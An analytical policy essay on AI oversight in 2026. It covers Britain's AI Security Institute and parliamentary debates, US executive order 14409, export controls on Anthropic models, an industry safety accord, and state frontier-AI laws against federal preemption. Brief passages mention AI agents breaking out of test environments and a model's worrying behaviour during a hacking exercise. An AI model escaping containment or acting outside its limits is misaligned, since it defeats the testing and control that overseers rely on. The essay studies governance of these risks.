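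Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reached a broader conclusion about existing law. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the legal landscape as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress. It objected that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot or prevent risks. This counts against relying on regulation at the point of use, which puts most of the duties on those same organisations.

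Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dealt with frontier models directly. It questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic on 13 October, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then AISI and senior officials, as it described in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing Labour Party.

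The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but noted that AISI "is not a regulator". It warned that, as long as cooperation is voluntary, a company may keep a new model from testers until it is released, stay silent about an incident, or do nothing when public testers judge a model less safe than the company does. All three gaps had recently mattered. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, AI companies had no general duty to report incidents, and OpenAI alone decided what to do about AISI's results on Astra.

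The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. Most of them correspond to one of the five powers that AISI lacks.

| Gap identified by the committee | Nearest regulatory power |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | Set a standard |
| 2. No statutory powers of access to models | Obtain access and information |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Obtain access and information |
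| 4. Insufficient controls on training, containment and use inside the company before release | Set a standard |
| 5. No proof of safety before release | Set a standard |
| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | Obtain access and information |
| 7. No powers to restrict or halt deployment | Halt a release |
| 8. Insufficient safeguards for irreversible release | Halt a release |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | Penalise, through the courts |
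| 10. Insufficient protection for whistleblowers | Obtain access and information |

The eighth gap concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall downloaded copies, so testing an open-weight model after release is much less useful. The committee noted that Chinese developers are producing more and more of these models.

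The committee made recommendations on every gap. It wants statutory powers to secure access, for which AISI now relies on goodwill. It also wants Britain to have the power to restrict or stop a model's deployment. It argues that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept, a decision the companies now make.

The committee thought access powers would not be enough and that Britain might need five approaches together: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Unlike a duty to submit to tests, a duty to prevent harm makes the developer responsible for what happens, so a company could breach it even after passing every AISI test.

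The committee's recommendations do not bind ministers, and two of its own points make them harder to carry out. It wants to protect the voluntary cooperation that has served AISI well, while adding powers that companies might resent. It also accepts that firms based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models.

### A cyber security bill with a clause on AI

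By the time the committee reported, the government had begun to legislate more narrowly. On 12 October it announced measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It would extend the use of AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems, after two pilots had helped find and fix more than 1,000. It would look at how companies could report serious incidents and near misses. It also promised to "explore strengthening" the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control.

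Narayan, who by then attended Cabinet, gave the reasoning in a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created a factory inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that protecting people takes institutions with deep expertise as well as new laws, and he described AISI, with more than 100 technical experts, as such an institution.

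The history supports his point about capable staff, but Britain already had factory laws in 1833 and lacked inspectors to enforce them. In 2026, the staff of its AI testing institute had no equivalent law to enforce.

Narayan also said "We will legislate wherever necessary". He told companies not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, but this was advice, and no British authority could have penalised a company for ignoring it.

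A week later the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government understand how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent repeats. The details would come later, after consultation with industry, in secondary legislation, which ministers write under powers an act gives them.

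Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly. In her account, it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the bill could, on her reading, cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier.

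Smith was writing to oppose the clause, so she had reason to describe its powers as broadly as possible. Burnham's office described the bill more modestly on 30 November. It mentioned tougher rules for essential services, a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours and larger fines, but no power to test AI models. If Smith is right, though, the bill would give ministers a legal way to get some of the access that AISI now has to ask for. It would still fall short of the bill Labour had planned in 2024, because the duty would apply only to developers whose models essential services had adopted.

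She also complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which left Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. Ministers had gone more than two years without publishing a bill on frontier AI before they sought powers over AI companies in a bill on another subject.

### The institute's letter and the government's answer

On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks. He asked them to publish the letter, and it appeared the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*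 (2026).

If nobody can show that safety methods will work on the next generation of models, a good test result today gives little assurance about a model released next year.

Burnham answered the same afternoon before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the other Commons committees. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out what he announced. He warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He created a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. Britain was about to take over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and he wanted its members to agree on four guardrails:

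- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails address much the same issues as the gaps in incident reporting and independent verification that the committee had described 12 days earlier. Burnham differed from the committee on how to introduce them. He sought an international agreement, to be called the Manchester Compact, and proposed no British law to implement the guardrails in the meantime.

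Burnham gave AISI new tasks but no new powers. It would publish proposed international standards, and other countries could draw on its expertise. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with "independent evaluation of their AI models". The recent Budget had added £500 million for several purposes, including testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The only bill he promised to pass was the one on cyber security.

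On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ended any doubt about a wider law when he told the BBC that a law to slow or regulate frontier AI could cut Britain off from the most advanced models. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed a legal duty to test models independently before release. He said that having rules but no companies to regulate would be as bad as having companies without rules. Liam Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

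Reynolds was rejecting an idea that had support inside the state. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for testing before release to become the norm. Two years earlier, ministers from Reynolds's own party had planned something similar, a law requiring companies to submit their models to AISI.

### Why the bill stalled

The delays of 2025 are poor evidence that testing displaced the law. The reported reasons were relations with Washington, investment and copyright, and all three would have existed without AISI. A government anxious to please the Trump administration would still have had cause to shelve a bill that fell mainly on American companies. Having AISI may have made ministers more comfortable about waiting, but nothing they are reported to have said at the time shows it.

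The record for 2026 is less favourable to the institute. When the government was asked in April about compulsory safety assessments, Narayan brought up AISI's evidence-gathering. In November, Burnham responded to AISI's warning that safety methods might not hold by offering companies more of AISI's help. The displacement argument predicts this pattern. But Burnham did not say that testing made a law unnecessary, and he could have offered the same help alongside a bill.

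Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials feared a new regulator could make AISI lose its early access to American models. If that fear influenced the decision, AISI's existence became a reason against the law. Critics usually expect an institute to prevent regulation by calming the public so that nobody demands rules. Here the public and the prime minister were alarmed, but officials wanted to protect AISI's access. AISI had recently shown the value of early access by finding that two OpenAI systems could break its hardest hacking test in five hours.

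Reynolds, however, was worried about Britain's access to frontier models in general, which its businesses and cyber defences rely on. A business secretary in a country with no testing institute would have the same worry, so it is hard to say how much of the government's reluctance in December was due to AISI.

The worry about access is weakened by the fact that Britain can lose it even without a law. In September it lost early access for 17 days because the White House asked for it. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union, which has an AI law. The difference of four percentage points is at best a rough guide to how a British law might affect releases, since the EU's law covers far more than testing and the EU also has other rules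 that slow releases. It suggests that a law would be more likely to delay some products than to cut Britain off from the frontier. Companies might react more strongly to a power to halt their releases than to a duty to submit them for testing, and Reynolds did not distinguish the two.

There is also evidence that AISI has kept the case for legislation alive. Its letter gave Burnham official grounds for calling the situation dangerous, and the committee could describe in detail what a regulator would need because AISI had spent three years working without it. But the summer's incidents probably did more. Onwurah's letter began with one of them, and the committee's summary cites AI agents that broke out of test environments as a reason for the loss of public trust. AISI made legislators better informed, but its tests alone probably would not have put the subject on so many committees' agendas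 in one autumn.

On balance, the bill stalled for reasons largely unrelated to testing, but AISI's dependence on voluntary access has since become one of the obstacles to reviving it. The cyber bill complicates this conclusion. If its clause gives ministers the powers that Smith describes, the government asked Parliament in October for authority to make some developers test their models, and in December its business secretary called a general duty to test models counter-productive. Ministers would then have accepted compulsory testing where a model serves a hospital or a power company, but rejected it for the release of a model.

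## The United States: voluntary testing under an executive order

Donald Trump's second administration began by opposing AI regulation, and it has never asked for a general power to approve AI models. Instead, it has expanded voluntary testing. But in June 2026 it used export controls, a legal power over trade with foreigners, to take two of Anthropic's newest models off the market.

### CAISI's agreements and record

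CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

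NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes work aimed mainly at national security. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, the kind of access AISI asks for in Britain. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

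CAISI's work is hard to judge from that number because NIST did not list the models or describe the findings, and a single evaluation might mean two days of automated questions or two months of expert work. NIST credited the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gave no example.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had no provision for informing the public about the tests. CAISI still published some reports until June, when administration officials told it to pause them while agencies carried out Trump's new order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

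Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement names Meta, although Meta had agreed at Bletchley to let public agencies test its models. CAISI could not require Meta to sign. Meta's absence matters because it has released several models as open weights, and testing such models after release is much less useful. Meta came closer to the government later in 2026, when it attended a White House meeting on testing in August and signed a safety accord in September.

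### The order that Trump first postponed

Anthropic's Mythos Preview changed the administration's approach. The company announced in April that the model could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems on its own, and shared it with 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. When Anthropic proposed adding another 70, the White House objected. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, officials cited national security and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and its existing users. Their objection was therefore partly meant to protect the government's own access.

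Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that by early May the administration was considering a plan to make the Pentagon test any model used by federal, state or local government. The plan would have made testing compulsory, but only for those models, so a developer could still have released an untested model to everyone else.

The White House then drafted an executive order on access to new models. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump postponed the signing ceremony because of concerns about the policy, but signed a similar order less than two weeks later, on 2 June.

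The Washington lobbying firm BGR compared the May draft with the signed order in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The signed order gives the government a maximum of 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other partners, down from 90 in the draft. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI, to the list of officials to consult.

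If those were the main changes, the shelved draft was stricter only about time, and companies could have declined to take part under either version. The amount of time does affect which tests are possible. Based on AISI's 2024 timings, 30 days is enough for automated tests and manual probing, 90 would probably have been enough for work by outside experts too, and 14 might have been enough only for the automated tests.

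### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It cannot create new duties for private companies unless Congress has already given the president the power to impose them. Trump's order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a commitment not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Section 2 covers the defense of computer systems and includes a Treasury-led clearinghouse through which agencies and companies would find and repair software flaws together. Section 3 covers frontier models.

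Under Section 3(a), officials must develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and set a classified threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that breaks codes and secures government communications, decides which models qualify. The director consults other officials, including the head of CISA, the federal cyber security agency. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

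The threshold concerns only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tends to act outside its limits, would not be covered unless it was also highly capable at hacking. AISI's most worrying result on Astra was about the model's behavior during a hacking exercise, which a measure of hacking skill would not detect.

Section 3(b) of the order requires agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners, which may be well before the public release. A developer that offers only three days of access has still taken part.

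The partners' role is to help protect critical infrastructure, such as banks, utilities and hospitals. Under the order, a model can therefore reach the public unchanged after defenders have used it to repair the weaknesses it can exploit. AISI, by contrast, mostly reports flaws to developers so that they can fix their models. Early access also helps the government use the models itself. The Congressional Research Service observes that the review gives agencies time to test models for offensive as well as defensive uses. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

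Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An agency therefore cannot cite the order as its authority for a licensing scheme, but the clause does not prevent it from restricting a model under another law. Section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already have by law.

Under section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. So if officials began to treat the voluntary review as compulsory, a company could not sue them for breaching the order.

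The Congressional Research Service lists several weaknesses in the order. It does not define a covered frontier model, and it relies on existing budgets. Reviews could miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the reviews were too short. Federal computer systems would also hold details of many companies' models, which hackers could try to steal.

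Unlike the 2026 order, President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The 2026 order increases federal oversight compared with the 16 months after that revocation, but it does not restore the binding duty to report.

### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

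In the same month as the order, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that this effectively took both models off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again.

Export controls let the government require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technology reach foreigners. On its face, such a rule would not stop Americans from using an American model, yet both models were unavailable worldwide. This was probably because a company that serves a model over the internet cannot easily prove which users are foreign, so the safest way to comply is to switch the model off for everyone.

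The directive gave officials several of the powers that the executive order does not.

| Power | Executive Order 14409 | Export controls, as used in June |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain access and information | Developers may offer up to 30 days | Indirectly, since a company that wants its model back has reason to open it to officials |
| Set a standard | A secret threshold for which models are covered, but no level of safety they must reach | Officials judge what is secure enough in the individual case |
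| Require a fix | No | In effect, while the model stays off the market |
| Halt a release | No | Yes |
| Penalise | No | Yes, for breaching the controls |

The June episode is strong evidence that government evaluation does not serve the same function as binding regulation. Anthropic had been sharing models with the American testers since 2024, and the administration had just ordered a larger voluntary scheme. Yet when officials became worried enough about particular models, they used a power to halt them. Asking the company might have worked too, but officials evidently did not want to depend on its consent.

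The episode is poor evidence that export controls are a good replacement for a law on frontier AI. Export law exists to keep technology from foreigners, but many of the dangers testers look for do not depend on the user's nationality. American criminals could misuse a model just as foreign ones could. A model could also attack outside systems during a test in the developer's own offices, without having been exported to anyone.

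### Cooperation under threat

A company that declines the review breaks no law. But *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the scheme voluntary "in form" and points to the substantial machinery around it, including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-managed review period. After June, developers also knew that officials were willing to withdraw a model.

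Other companies cooperated in the weeks that followed. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 21 July Google said it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. OpenAI had signed its agreement almost two years earlier and Google DeepMind had signed in May, so both would probably have handed over their models even without the directive, although the timing is consistent with fear of it. The threat is more likely to have affected what they did next, such as how long they were willing to wait and which changes they accepted.

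Companies also had commercial reasons to cooperate. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) described large technology companies pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. A developer that hopes to sell to the Pentagon has reason to stay on good terms with it even if nobody threatens its next release.

Anthropic's experience suggests that taking part in voluntary testing does not protect a company, which could weaken the testing. If a frightening result may lead officials to take a model off the market, a developer has a reason to offer a less capable version, supply fewer documents or delay the tests until it has little time left to change anything. The Congressional Research Service warns that participants may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the company's own attempts to break its safeguards. Companies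 answer such questions more freely when the answers cannot be used against them. A regulator faces the same problem but, unlike CAISI, can usually punish a company that withholds information.

The best evidence that the scheme is voluntary would be a company that refused to take part and faced no consequences. Meta is the closest example because it kept releasing models without an announced CAISI agreement. Staying out therefore seems to have been a real option, at least before Mythos Preview. A company whose model is now near the NSA's threshold can still legally refuse, but it cannot know whether officials would respond with export controls.

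The June directive also complicates the argument that ruling out legislation weakens a government's voluntary scheme by removing the threat that leads companies to volunteer. The Trump administration could reject a licensing law and still put pressure on developers, because it already had a power it could use to stop a model. Britain's AISI has had no such power behind it. This difference is one reason the American record cannot show how well purely voluntary testing works.

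### A framework that only participants may read

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete but would not describe its contents or name anyone who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day staff went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, including some smaller firms. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Only participating companies would receive the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

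Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Tucker reported that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds that the leaked parts of the framework do not seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety. That criticism is plausible because the order's threshold measures only hacking.

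Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, objected to the security agencies' role. She said in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, because criminals could use a published hacking benchmark to learn which models are worth misusing. AISI also keeps parts of its methods confidential. But the order classifies only the benchmarking, and it neither requires nor forbids publication of the framework. Axios expected the framework to contain rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the security of models in government hands. The government could publish most of those rules, as well as the timetable for a review and how developers should request one, without revealing any test questions.

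Axios could not establish in August whether any foreign governments would count as trusted partners. The White House's September request to withhold new models from AISI showed that even a close ally might have to wait for access.

### What companies lose without public standards or appeals

A company cannot plan a release around a threshold for coverage that it has not seen. Suppose a developer expects to finish a model in March and release it in April. If the model is covered, the government may want access for 30 days before any outside partner gets it, which could delay the release until May. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised clients to consider whether their release schedules should allow for that period. The developer can ask officials whether the model is covered, but by then it has already paid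 for training.

The company also cannot check how officials scored its model. Small choices can change a result a lot, as the treatment of refusals did in OpenAI's biology test on Astra. OpenAI could see the difference because it ran the test itself. If the NSA made a similar choice in a classified benchmark and shared only the conclusion, the developer could not tell whether its model was really over the threshold.

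Secret rules can also distort competition. Companies that attended the August meeting could begin preparing while others had to guess at the rules. Nolan reported that critics worried Washington was quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. The choice of trusted partners can distort competition too, because a security company with early access to a powerful model has an advantage over rivals that must wait. Officials may choose the partners for good reasons, but an excluded company has no published criteria it can use to contest the decision.

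Companies have few ways to appeal. The executive order gives them no enforceable rights, and the main American export statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging agencies in court. A company could still argue that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but such a case might last longer than the model's commercial life. Most developers would prefer to negotiate, but private agreements give later companies no precedent to rely on.

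A licensing law could be slower and more burdensome than the present system, but it would normally state the grounds for refusing a release, set a deadline for the decision and provide an appeal. In June, Anthropic faced a power comparable to a licensing authority's despite the lack of a frontier AI law, and there was no public standard that its models had to meet.

If officials restore access to a model after security work, outsiders cannot judge whether the work was adequate or whether the restriction was necessary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a set of proposals for strengthening the order, objects to accepting AI's results on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same objection applies to a government review that outsiders cannot examine.

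### The September accord and the October task force

The administration's next step relied on the companies' own controls. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

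- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and tries to ensure that they do not break into outside systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company repairs the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- A committee of independent board members oversees the work and receives the reports.

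Testing by a government body is not one of the four. An outside evaluator could in principle be CAISI, but a company could also hire a private firm. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia, two of the six signatories, had no announced CAISI agreement when they signed.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance said the same day that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

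People who signed or promoted the accord disagreed about what should follow. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interpreted the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures.

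Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, leads it with Clayton, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Its members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

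By mid-October the task force had started work and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The warning was stronger than the accord's language, but Congress had not passed a frontier AI law for the task force to enforce. Outside groups were still trying to influence its work later that month, when Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models, DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The task force's report is due in February 2027.

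So far, the American record gives only limited support to the claim that government testing displaces law. The administration was hostile to regulation before it created its testing framework, and without the framework it might have had no pre-release review at all. Skadden thought the voluntary scheme could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The accord is better evidence of displacement, because the White House offered it after a summer of incidents while rejecting calls for new rules. But the accord relies on companies to police themselves and private auditors to check them, so if it has weakened the demand for law, CAISI's tests are not the main cause.

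## Federal testing in exchange for limits on state law

Trump's September accord and October task force created no new legal duties for frontier developers, but the largest developers already had duties under state law. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a statute on frontier AI. OpenAI and members of Congress have proposed different federal schemes to replace these laws, and under some of them a company that cooperated with government testers would be exempt from state rules.

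A law can substitute federal testing for a state rule in two ways. Under a deemed-compliance clause, a state treats a developer that meets a federal standard as having met the state's standard. Under preemption, federal law overrides state law on the same matter.

Congress has been wary of preempting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year pause on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank. The administration then issued an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined funding restrictions for states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS. Neither the proposed pause nor the order offered federal testing in return for limiting state law.

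### What California, New York and Illinois require

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, use largely the same definitions.

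In all three states, a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis of SB 53 puts the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The table draws on comparisons by CSIS and the Future of Privacy Forum.

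| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
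| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

These laws give states some power to obtain information, set standards and penalise companies. They leave testing to the developers, and none includes the shutdown requirement that made SB 1047 controversial. CSIS found that legislators in California and New York also considered requiring outside assessments but dropped the requirement before the final text.

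The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) allows developers to follow a federal standard in place of state rules, but only for incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose. The federal reporting standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard complies with the state's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets that standard, and violates California law if it falls short.

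The clause does not affect the duty to publish a framework. CAISI's testing agreements would not qualify under it anyway, because they are contracts with individual companies and set no general standard for reporting incidents. Even if New York and Illinois accepted federal incident reports in the same way, a developer there would still have to publish a framework.

### OpenAI's changing offer

OpenAI had asked for a much broader exchange in March 2025, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, answered a White House request for ideas on AI policy. Lehane (2025) proposed a "purely voluntary and optional" partnership between AI companies and the federal government, perhaps run by a redesigned version of the testing institute that became CAISI. The government would learn about the companies' models and their risks. Participating companies would get help in winning federal contracts and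 protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave the vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such rules and acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress.

The proposal is a clear case of legal substitution. A company would become exempt from binding rules by joining a programme it was free to leave, and its models would not have to reach any set level of safety.

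In August, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI made a similar request in a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). It asked California to consider a developer compliant with the state's requirements if the developer had either signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or entered a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI had entered such an agreement and had announced that it would sign the code.

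Lehane argued that federal agencies could run tests that a state could not, because some require sensitive information and national security expertise. He was right, but under his proposal the developer would have qualified by signing the agreement, whatever the tests later found. SB 53 also gives the public a published account of how the company manages risk, which a confidential federal test does not. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds objected that the letter treated CAISI's agreements as equivalent to regulatory compliance when they are custom arrangements for specific tests. Seven weeks after the letter, Newsom signed a law that accepts federal equivalents only for incident reports.

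By June 2026 OpenAI's proposal had changed. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for federal legislation, accepts most of the duties in the three state laws and proposes that Congress adopt them nationally. Large developers would publish frameworks, report incidents and hire an outside auditor each year. Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, developers would have to put the most capable models through its evaluation before release. Congress would then preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks".

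OpenAI also changed its position on liability. In 2025 it wanted liability protections for companies that took part in testing, but the blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms. The earlier proposals would have replaced state duties with voluntary testing, while the blueprint would replace them with federal duties and compulsory testing.

However, CAISI would have no power over the release. It would recommend changes, and the developer would decide what to do and publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose the deadline were 30 days and four companies submitted models in the same month. If CAISI had staff for only two thorough evaluations, the other two models could legally be released without one.

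*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the evaluation requirement would bind companies only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Khan also points out that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability all depend on the term. Her most serious objection is that Congress can preempt state law in a sentence, while CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests, including ways to measure loss of control. If preemption came first, developers would be free of the state rules before the federal ones worked.

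Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Both companies supported compulsory testing but disagreed about whether a bad result should have legal consequences.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill for comment. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preempting state law, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had motivated her. Evidence of a model's abilities therefore helped produce a legislative proposal, although the company that built the model was the first to provide that evidence.

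The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, compared with its current $15 million. CAISI would evaluate AI systems, but the draft gives it no power to make developers hand over their models. Its binding role would be licensing private auditors ("independent verification organisations" in the draft).

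Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have four main duties:

- **Framework:** publish a safety framework within a year of enactment, and follow it.
- **Audit:** hire a licensed auditor within a year and every six months after that, and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
- **Model report:** publish the results of risk assessments before or at the release of each new frontier model.
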